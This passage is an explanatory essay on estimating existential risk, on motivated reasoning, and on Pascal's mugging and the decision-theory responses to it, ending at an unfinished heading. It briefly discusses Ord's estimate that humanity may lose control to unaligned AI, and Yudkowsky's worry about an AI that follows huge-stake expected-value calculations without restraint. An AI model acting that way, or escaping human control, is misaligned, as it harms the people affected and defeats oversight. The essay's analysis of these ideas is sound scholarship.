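# Motivated Reasoning and Pascal's Mugging in Existential-Risk Estimation

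## How an estimate of catastrophe becomes a research priority

An existential risk is the risk of an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Extinction risk is only the risk that all humans die. A civilisation that collapses and never recovers, or that ends up in a dystopia it cannot leave, counts towards existential risk but not extinction risk. So for any threat and period, the estimate of existential risk should be at least as high as the estimate of extinction risk. Philosophers and scientists have published both kinds of estimate since at least the 1990s, and they don't always make clear which kind they are giving.

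People use estimates of existential risk to decide what to work on. Money and researchers are scarce, and nobody can observe a sample of human extinctions to learn which threats are worst. People usually choose by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A vaccine programme with a one in ten chance of saving a thousand lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of a hundred lives, so by this measure it beats a programme that is certain to save ninety. The stake is the amount that could be gained or lost, here a thousand lives.

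### The four factors

For a research project that aims to prevent a catastrophe, the expected value of each dollar depends on four numbers:

$$\text{value per dollar} = \frac{S \times p \times f}{C}$$

S is the stake, p is the probability of the catastrophe without the project, f is the share of that probability that the project removes, and C is the cost.

Suppose a laboratory asks for $10 million to work on a threat that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and its work would remove one ten-thousandth of that chance. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the project would save 800 expected lives at $12,500 each. If we also count everyone who would live later if humanity survived, say 10^16 people, the same project would save a billion expected lives at one cent each. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a similar estimate by the philosophers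 Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that early efforts to detect asteroids saved lives at an expected fourteen cents each.

A funder can usually be confident about only one of the four factors, C. The share f is hard to estimate because the research has to succeed, somebody has to adopt the result, and the adoption has to make the difference between catastrophe and survival. It is also easy to confuse f with the product p × f, because "a 10 per cent reduction in risk" could mean a relative cut or an absolute one. A project that lowers a risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent makes a relative cut of a tenth, which is f, and an absolute cut of two percentage points, which is p × f.

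### Bostrom's sum

The most famous calculation of this type comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom imagines that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a stable population of one billion. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or a little over 10^16 lives at current lifespans. He then supposes that somebody reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth of it is 10^-8, so the expected gain is

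$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

or a hundred million lives. Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run as software, either of which would make the stake far larger. Thorstad disputes the word "conservative" and thinks that this sum and others like it inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

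Bostrom chose 10^-8 as a reduction small enough to seem easy to achieve, to show how much even that would be worth. He did not measure it or claim that any particular project achieves it. Because the figure is the product p × f, the risk multiplied by the fraction of it removed, it could describe very different projects. A project would need to remove only about 6 × 10^-8 of a one-in-six risk, but one per cent of a one-in-a-million risk.

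If people settled other planets, the population might be a trillion rather than a billion, which would raise the estimate a thousandfold to 10^11 lives. Keeping the population at a billion but cutting the risk by 10^-5 rather than 10^-8 also gives 10^11. The estimate is equally sensitive to both inputs, and the evidence doesn't determine either one precisely. Nobody knows within a factor of a thousand how many people will ever live, and detecting a change of 10^-8 in the probability by counting catastrophes would require observing well over a hundred million Earths.

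The uncertainty also compounds. If the stake and the reduction in risk could each be off by three orders of magnitude in either direction, Bostrom's hundred million lives could be anything from a hundred to a hundred trillion. Someone who wants a large or small answer can find one in that range without making an arithmetical mistake.

### Ord's table

Bostrom's calculation covers existential risk as a whole, but a funder choosing between threats needs a value of p for each. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated these values in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, giving the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

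| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks (permanent dystopia, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
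| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 |

The first four rows account for about 98 per cent of the sum, and artificial intelligence alone for more than half. These rows also have the least evidence behind them, whereas natural disasters have a long record. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord points out that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so natural risk must be much lower than that, regardless of anyone's preferences.

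No comparable record exists for artificial intelligence. Ord gets his 1 in 10 by multiplying two judgements: a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. In a passage of the book quoted in the blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he starts from "our overall impressions" and adjusts them in light of the science. He rejects starting from a tiny number and waiting for hard evidence to raise it, but admits that the starting point can matter where evidence is thin.

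He also told Wiblin and colleagues that he had kept these subjective estimates separate from the book's scientific figures, and that readers need not accept them. In the table's caption, he warns that each number could easily be three times higher or lower. That range puts artificial intelligence between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and engineered pandemics between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. The top two named threats could therefore change places, but neither could rank below nuclear war.

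In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) found a factor of three surprisingly narrow as a margin of error for Ord's estimates, and suspected that people may remain unsure how many zeros belong on such numbers even after years of research. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates gives that suspicion some support. Attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 2 per cent for human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put extinction from the same cause at 0.0002 per cent over a century, which is ten thousand times lower. Fodor asked readers not to take his number very seriously. The two questions also differ a little in wording and period, but not enough to explain a gap of that size.

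Evidence can still change some estimates. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that existential risk from climate change had fallen. One reason was that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme cases less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, partly because of the invasion of Ukraine.

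Ord's estimate of one in six assumes that humanity will take the risks seriously and respond; if it carried on mostly ignoring them, he would say one in three. Anyone who uses one in six as p in the formula has therefore already assumed that a good deal of protective work gets done, possibly including the project under evaluation. The estimate also covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction. In the interview, Wiblin introduces the table as the chance of each threat "causing a human extinction", and Ord clarifies in his reply that he also means irrevocable collapse.

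Aird's post moves quickly from risk estimates to priorities. After noting that "other" and "unforeseen" human-made risks came out at about 20 and 33 times the risk from nuclear war, he asks whether 80,000 Hours should write profiles of some of these threats and whether individuals should shift their careers and donations towards them. He cautions that the estimates mainly describe the scale of each problem, not how tractable it is or how many people already work on it. In the formula, Ord gives p, but a research priority also needs f and C.

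Other writers use the figures in further calculations. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, with the risk from artificial superintelligence. It calculates that if these were the only two dangers, delaying superintelligence by a year would cut AI risk by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent of natural risk. The case for delay in that scenario depends almost entirely on the AI figure, which, unlike the figure for natural risk, has no track record to support it.

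Ord thinks that someone who put the risk from artificial intelligence at one in a hundred should still regard it as a key global priority. Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, replies that the size of the risk does matter, partly because Ord's central thesis is that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk. Much of this disagreement depends on what is being compared. A tenfold error in p makes little difference when the alternative is an ordinary charity, because the stake of 10^16 lives is so large. But two existential threats have roughly the same stake, which cancels out, so p, f and C determine the ranking and a tenfold error in p can put the wrong threat first.

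### Motive, error, selection and lying

The least constrained factors have a large effect on the estimate, which raises the question of whether the people who estimate them want a particular answer. Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or recall evidence. It is easy to confuse with other causes of the same wrong number.

A biologist who runs a pandemic-defence laboratory might tell a funder that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 30, when a fair reading of the evidence would give 1 in 3,000. She may have misplaced a decimal point, an honest error that she would correct just as readily if it had made the risk look too small. Or she may believe the risk is 1 in 3,000 and lie because the laboratory needs money.

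If she is a motivated reasoner, she believes the 1 in 30 estimate and would bet on it. She spends an afternoon looking for flaws in a paper that puts the risk low, but files one that puts it high without the same scrutiny. Every flaw she finds may be real, but the unequal effort distorts her view of the risk, and she may not realize it.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people, arguments or estimates observed are not a representative sample. It can occur without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose a thousand biologists each make a careful but noisy estimate of the risk, and the thirty with the highest estimates go to work on pandemic defence. The average estimate within the field will then be too high, even though nobody's wishes influenced their estimate. Telling those thirty to be more objective would not help much, but asking the other 970 for their estimates would.

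Motives can bias an estimate of risk in either direction. An engineer whose product would lose its market if regulators thought it dangerous has a reason to find the risk small, and so does an ordinary reader who doesn't want to change careers because of it. But having a motive in either direction doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. The Slate Star Codex reviewer expected Ord to be alarmist, because his book argues that people should take these risks extremely seriously, but found that he repeatedly rebutted bad arguments for worry. That counts in Ord's favour, although it is most reassuring where there was good science to check the arguments against. The same reviewer thought the section on pandemics, where the unknowns are larger, felt rushed, and engineered pandemics are one of the four categories that make up nearly all of Ord's total risk estimate.

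Distortion can enter at four points between a possible catastrophe and a research budget. The first is the decision rule. If the rule is to multiply the probability by the stake and always act on the result, a large enough stake will outweigh any doubt about the probability. Pascal's mugging is the extreme case, in which a vast promised payoff makes an absurd offer look worth accepting despite its tiny probability. The second is the judgement of probability, which may shift because the outcome is so terrible or because the person judging has something to gain. The third is the selection of estimates and estimators, which can leave funders looking at an unrepresentative set even if every judgement is sound. The fourth is the valuation of research, which can go wrong even when the probability is exactly right, if somebody overstates the stake or how much of the risk a project would remove.

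## Pascal's mugging and the attempts to block it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about the rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger still.

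The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the threat is negligible in the calculation only if its probability is about as small as the number is large. Yudkowsky doubted that the usual formal methods would make it that small. One of them, Solomonoff induction, formalizes Occam's razor by giving each hypothesis a prior (its probability before considering the evidence) of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so adding that number to a threat barely lowers the prior. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he worried about an AI that followed the calculation and had no instinct to dismiss the result, and he asked philosophers to find the flaw.

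*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to give him ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal isn't tempted, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres and thinks he is much less likely to keep this larger promise.

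The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite reward. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. They agree that the 10 livres are worth one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} - 1 = 99 \text{ happy days}$$

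and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's wager, his argument for believing in God, relies on an infinite reward. Critics can reply that a god who rewards only atheists cancels a god who rewards only believers, even if one is far less likely than the other, because any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. They can also doubt that infinite value makes sense. Neither reply works against the mugger, whose offer is finite. He might kill the people only if his victim *does* pay, but Yudkowsky argues that the two possibilities would cancel only if they were exactly equally likely. Even a minute difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh everything else at stake.

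### When some offer always wins

Suppose the mugger promises a payoff of size N. Call its value V(N), the probability that paying him will produce it p(N), and the cost of paying c. Paying has the higher expected value when

$$p(N) \times V(N) > c$$

If value has no upper limit, and p(N) falls slowly enough that p(N)V(N) has no upper limit either, the mugger can raise N until the offer's expected value exceeds any loss from paying. The table shows the expected number of happy days from three offers, under three ways of assigning the probability. Paying the mugger means giving up one happy day.

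| Days promised (N) | Probability fixed at 10^-16 | Probability 10^-16 ÷ √N | Probability 10^-16 ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 | 10^-7 | 10^-16 |
| 10^34 | 10^18 | 10 | 10^-16 |
| 10^40 | 10^24 | 10,000 | 10^-16 |

With a fixed probability, Pascal hands over his wallet at the first offer. In the middle column, his probability falls tenfold whenever the promise grows a hundredfold, but he still hands it over at the second offer. He keeps his wallet however much the mugger promises only in the last column, where the probability falls as fast as the promise grows.

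### Penalising large promises

Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that would take a lot of computation to simulate. He called this a hack. It would also lower the probability that distant galaxies exist, because a painted backdrop of tiny lights would take less computation.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested something more targeted in a comment of 21 October 2007 under Yudkowsky's post. A world can contain vast numbers of people, but it would be surprising if their fate depended on the particular person in front of you. In a world where one person controls what happens to N others, someone picked at random has only about a 1 in N chance of being that person. The leverage penalty therefore divides the probability of a claim by the number of people it would put in someone's power. If the claim involves 10^n people, the penalty is 10^-n and the two cancel, which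 gives the last column of the table. (Holden Karnofsky's proposal to pull extraordinary estimates back towards a prior also makes large claims count for less.)

The penalty is hard to overcome even when the claim is true. Suppose a real wizard controls the fate of 10^40 people and performs a miracle to prove it. If there is a one in a billion chance that a spectator would hallucinate such a miracle, seeing it can make his claim at most about a billion times more likely. A probability that began at 10^-40 would still be no higher than about 10^-31. The penalty is also based on the number of people affected, so it doesn't block Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal alone. Blocking that version would require a penalty based on days of experience as well, and it's less obvious why Pascal should think of himself as a random draw from days.

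### Putting a ceiling on value

Another remedy leaves the probability alone and caps utility, the number that represents how much an outcome counts in a decision. If Pascal's utility could never exceed the equivalent of 10 billion happy days, then a 10^-16 chance of any outcome would be worth at most a millionth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. This works only if the cap is low enough. With a cap of 10^20 days, the same probability could be worth 10,000 days, and Pascal would still pay.

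Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a low ceiling on utility affects ordinary gambles. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the ceiling, and consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Since the extra happy years add almost nothing to utility, the extra second of misery can make the first bet better.

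A ceiling on value can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was just as good, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the historians are right, the world is near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, there is plenty of room for improvement. An action that helps a few people only if the theory is true may therefore be better than one that helps everyone if it is false, even though the theory is almost certainly false.

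A ceiling is also more plausible for some goods than others. Someone might think that the billionth year of her own life would add little. It's harder to believe that saving a person matters less because many other people are already safe, or that another year of torture is less bad because there have been so many.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Most people instinctively treat a probability of 10^-16 as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed neglecting very small probabilities in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting after him. Part of Monton's case is that people live only once. Maximising expected value tends to work out over a long run of independent gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at these odds. Someone who accepted an offer like the mugger's every second would wait on average more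 than 300 million years for a win.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) replies that this is more persuasive for choices about one's own life than for moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on a great many choices by many people. If everyone took good long shots, some would succeed.

The threshold also makes the rule depend on how outcomes are divided, because any outcome can be split into finer ones until each falls below it. An existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute, so under a threshold of one in a billion, the risk is important when measured per century but negligible when measured per minute. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties.

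It avoids the problem of division but still treats gambles very differently on either side of the threshold. A gamble that could create 10^80 lives, with a probability just below the threshold, ranks no higher than one that could create a single life, with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure payoff, a 0.000011 chance of some large enough payoff is still better, unless value is bounded. Someone who objects to a gamble just below the threshold is unlikely to accept one just above it.

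The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people can't be expected to compute probabilities exactly, so they may treat any probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would apply to the cut-off itself. If people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those a little above it, such as 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities.

### Making the gamble optional

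In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) looks for a rule that lets people refuse the mugger without setting a ceiling or a threshold. The proposed rule rejects stochastically dominated options and permits the rest. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level.

On its own, stochastic dominance is a very weak requirement. A 50 per cent chance of saving ten lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one. But Tarsney points out that anyone who cares about the total value in the world is already very uncertain about that total, whatever she chooses. Suppose her uncertainty is so wide that each extra life raises the chance of the total passing a given level by about one in a billion. The gamble then raises that chance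 by about five in a billion, compared with one in a billion for the certain option. If this is true at every level, the gamble dominates and she has to take it, as expected value would also recommend.

Paying the mugger, by contrast, doesn't dominate refusing, so Pascal may refuse. If the money the mugger demands is worth one life, paying lowers the chance of passing a level by one in a billion. However large the prize, it can't raise that chance by more than the probability of receiving it, which is 10^-16.

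The dividing line depends on uncertainty about things that the choice doesn't affect. If she were so much more uncertain about the total that one life moved the chance by only 10^-20, a large enough offer from the mugger would dominate and she would have to pay. Tarsney recognises that it seems odd for background uncertainty to affect what a person ought to do, but defends the result. Where his rule permits refusing the mugger, it also permits paying, so someone looking for a reason to fund, or not to fund, a similar long shot will find that the rule allows either.

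### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas give a general reason why every remedy that changes how people rank gambles has problems. They imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2. Each trade seems excellent, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

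They prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three features:

- *Recklessness:* for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff that is better to have at that probability than the first payoff is to have for certain.
- *Timidity:* however strictly we define a slight fall in probability, there are cases where no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for one.
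- *Non-transitivity:* there are options A, B and C such that A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof starts with a guaranteed payoff. If timidity is false, there is always a better option with a larger payoff and a slightly lower probability. Repeating this step a finite number of times brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If betterness is transitive, the last option is better than the first, so recklessness follows. The proof does not assume expected value theory.

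Recklessness is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, a large enough good at that probability is better. Maximising expected value with no limit on value is fanatical. Bounded utility and tail discounting are timid, because an agent who uses either will eventually refuse the devil's trades. The leverage penalty is compatible with both recklessness and timidity, because it concerns how much probability to assign to a real stranger's claim, whereas the devil's probabilities are stipulated. Someone could therefore accept fanaticism and still refuse the mugger by applying the penalty.

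### Accepting the conclusion

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism, and Wilkinson admits that it is counterintuitive. He gives little weight to the intuition against it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. That weakens the intuition but doesn't support fanaticism itself, so he also offers arguments that don't rely on expected value.

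One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a principle he calls Scale Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. If fanaticism is false, there is some probability, say one in a billion, and some sure good, say saving 1,000 lives, such that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more lives is never better, however many lives it would save. Wilkinson then considers smaller sure goods.

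Perhaps a one in a billion chance of saving some vast number of people, V, is better than saving one person for certain. If we multiply both numbers of people by 1,000, the choice is between a one in a billion chance of saving 1,000 × V people and saving 1,000 people for certain. We have already assumed that saving any number of people at those odds is no better than saving 1,000 for certain. The ranking therefore changes even though both options grew by the same factor, which violates Scale Independence.

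Alternatively, a one in a billion chance of any amount of good might never be better than any sure good, however trivial. Any series of probabilities running from one in a billion up to certainty must then contain two neighbours where no amount of good at the lower probability beats any amount at the higher one. Otherwise a series of better and better trades would lead from a trivial sure good down to a one in a billion chance, contradicting the assumption. Since the probabilities can be spaced as closely as we like, an imperceptible difference in probability would matter more than the difference between a tiny amount of value and 10^(10^10) units of it. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

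A defender of bounded utility can reject Scale Independence, because a ceiling on utility makes the scale matter. Wilkinson replies that money and apples may matter less as they accumulate, but moral value can't, since by definition each unit adds the same amount. This reply is convincing if the goodness of an outcome grows in proportion to the number of good lives in it, as Wilkinson assumes, but not to anyone who thinks that value itself has a limit.

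Accepting fanaticism also makes it harder to avoid Pascal's original wager. Under recklessness, a tiny chance of some huge finite reward beats any sure finite good. The same chance of an infinite reward is at least as good, so it beats the sure good too. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession, because a person who reasons this way would give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one.

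### Replies to the defence

Beckstead and Thomas, like Wilkinson, also argue that people who reject fanaticism have to let irrelevant events affect their choices. If value has a ceiling, for instance, ending extreme poverty might be nearly worthless because distant galaxies are already full of happy people. In Wilkinson's example, someone choosing between charities would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

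Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, argues against Separability, the general principle that would support this argument. Separability requires that adding the same far-off prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that it conflicts with stochastic dominance. In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. This creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller. W stochastically dominates both X and Y, so Separability implies that having one copy of W nearby and another in a distant galaxy is better than having X nearby and Y far away.

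Russell then uses one extra coin flip to link the lotteries. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives one less than twice the result of W. On tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always give twice the result of W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs give the same number of lives in every case, which is a contradiction.

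So if all that matters is the number of happy lives, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance has to give up general Separability. Russell adds that restricted versions of the principle, with stronger supporting assumptions, can still yield an argument for fanaticism. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the Egyptian argument can be justified despite Russell's objection.

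Opponents of fanaticism have a similar difficulty. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three plausible principles: rankings never run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be made better or worse. He thinks that turning this into a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism requires much more contentious premises.

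In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox. He regards decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when the values become huge, since humans managed without it for most of history. This is a reasonable way to treat the mugger, but it is less helpful for a research budget, because the funder still has to decide how large a stake is too large for the tool and could set the limit wherever it protects a favourite project.

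### The condition for distortion

Whichever theory is right, Pascal makes a mistake in the dialogue that has little to do with decision theory. He lowers his probability that the mugger will deliver when the offer rises to 20,000 livres, but when the mugger offers magic, he gives one probability for *any* promise and lets the mugger choose the size of the reward afterwards. A larger promise is usually less credible, because a fraud can name any number while an honest benefactor can promise only what he can deliver. Large stakes distort the calculation when someone assigns a probability without considering the size of the promised outcome.

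The same mistake can arise without a mugger or magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) builds a version from plausible facts about the long-term future. Bostrom (2013) multiplied a risk reduction of 10^-8 by 10^16 future lives on Earth. Replacing the 10^16 with the far larger population of a civilisation spread across space, while keeping the 10^-8, makes the result enormously larger without any new evidence. But that population would exist only if people survived, settled other planets and flourished there, so the calculation also needs a probability for the settlement and flourishing.

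Sometimes part of the probability should stay the same as the number of lives at stake grows. The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth doesn't depend on whether we count the 8 billion people now alive or 10^16 people who might live later. But the chance that the impact would prevent 10^16 future lives depends on whether those people would otherwise have existed.

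## Whether work on existential risk depends on tiny probabilities

Critics sometimes dismiss research on existential risk as Pascal's mugging, and its defenders often answer that the catastrophe isn't improbable. The two sides may be talking about different probabilities. The baseline risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens if nobody works to prevent it. The field's chance is the probability that everybody's combined work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The contributor's chance is the probability that one person or one grant makes that difference.

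Suppose the baseline risk is 5 per cent, and the whole field would remove a fiftieth of it. The field's chance is then 0.1 per cent. If the field consists of a million equally useful grants, each one has a chance of

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{10^{6}} = 10^{-9}$$

or one in a billion. Someone who quotes 5 per cent and someone who quotes one in a billion could agree about every fact.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates the title's claim with a story. Everyone knows that God will flip a coin to send all of humanity to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The baseline risk of hell is 50 per cent, but the stranger is still a mugger, because the chance that paying him changes the outcome is minute. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have much better odds of making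 a difference, since most of them are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Those connections give them a route to influence, but don't show how often it works.

The one-in-a-billion grant also differs from the wallet in that the chances from separate grants add up. A million such grants would together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody, whereas a million wallets would achieve no more than one, because the stranger either can fix the coin or can't. Yudkowsky makes roughly this distinction in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*. He rejects all arguments about existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts, but accepts that each extra dollar in a large effort adds only a tiny probability of success. He thinks an argument becomes Pascal's wager when the entire route to a good outcome has a tiny probability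 and somebody uses the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of other uses for the money.

His practical reason is that biotechnology and artificial intelligence are advancing, so anything with only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world should have an alternative with a better chance of an equally large effect. This is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that work in at least one field has a decent chance of such an effect.

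Yudkowsky's post also retells an exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Fermi had dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky doesn't treat this as support for multiplying low probabilities by high impacts, partly because he doubts that Fermi's figure should have been so low.

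### Risks that people already pay to reduce

Societies also spend money to reduce risks much smaller than 5 per cent. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Airliners still carry more than one engine, and pilots rehearse losing one just after take-off. A pilot who skipped this training would almost certainly come to no harm, but few people think that doing it means falling for Pascal's mugging.

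This makes it hard to reject a one in a million chance on principle, although it leaves open what to do about a chance of 10^-60. The two cases also differ in how likely the spending is to achieve anything. The world's airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so a precaution that prevents a crash on one flight in a million prevents about 36 crashes a year, and the industry can be almost certain of preventing some. Extinction can happen only once, and the million grants in the example above have a 999 in 1,000 chance of making no difference to whether it does. Asteroid defence is a closer comparison. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million over the next century, and most people seem glad that somebody is looking out for them.

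Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He uses the rate of serious accidents in aviation, about three a year or roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough disaster. He would rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This reply concerns the baseline risk, so it doesn't distinguish a donor's case from that of Thornley's stranger. It works better for the decision that interests Price, which is whether to launch a dangerous technology. An authority that can stop the launch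 has a chance of preventing a disaster that is close to the baseline risk, while a donor to a research institute has far less control.

Voting and campaigning are more like research, because each person supplies a small part of a large effort. Wiblin, in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, puts the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He has never heard anyone reject campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. He guesses that a talented person who spent a career trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only one or two orders of magnitude lower, between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, for a much larger payoff.

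Wiblin also objects to ignoring probabilities below a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a million, a person with a one in 10 million chance of success should not attempt a project, but a hundred such people deciding together should. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who round tiny probabilities down to zero should still accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most.

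### Counting only people now alive

If a project is worth funding for the sake of people already alive, the case for it doesn't depend on a vast future population. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes such a case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), a post he wrote after joining the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million expected lives.

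The 0.1 per cent here has to be an absolute cut of a tenth of a percentage point. A relative cut of 0.1 per cent in a 5 per cent risk would save only about 400,000 expected lives, though that is still a large number and excludes anyone yet to be born. If a donor could otherwise save a life for, say, $5,000, the eight million expected lives saved by the absolute cut would justify spending $40 billion.

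But the calculation assumes, without giving a reason, that mathematicians can reduce the risk by this much. Gowers says he is far too uncertain about the risk to argue for a particular position. If mathematicians reduced the risk by one in 10 million instead, they would save 800 expected lives, and the work would be worth at most $4 million at the same rate.

Greaves and MacAskill have suggested a more cautious figure for AI, a lower bound of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $12,500 each. A $100,000 grant that was equally effective per dollar would have a one in a billion chance of making the difference, and would save eight expected lives. So a contributor with a one in a billion chance of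 making the difference isn't necessarily relying on an astronomical number of future people.

### Muggers with plausible premises

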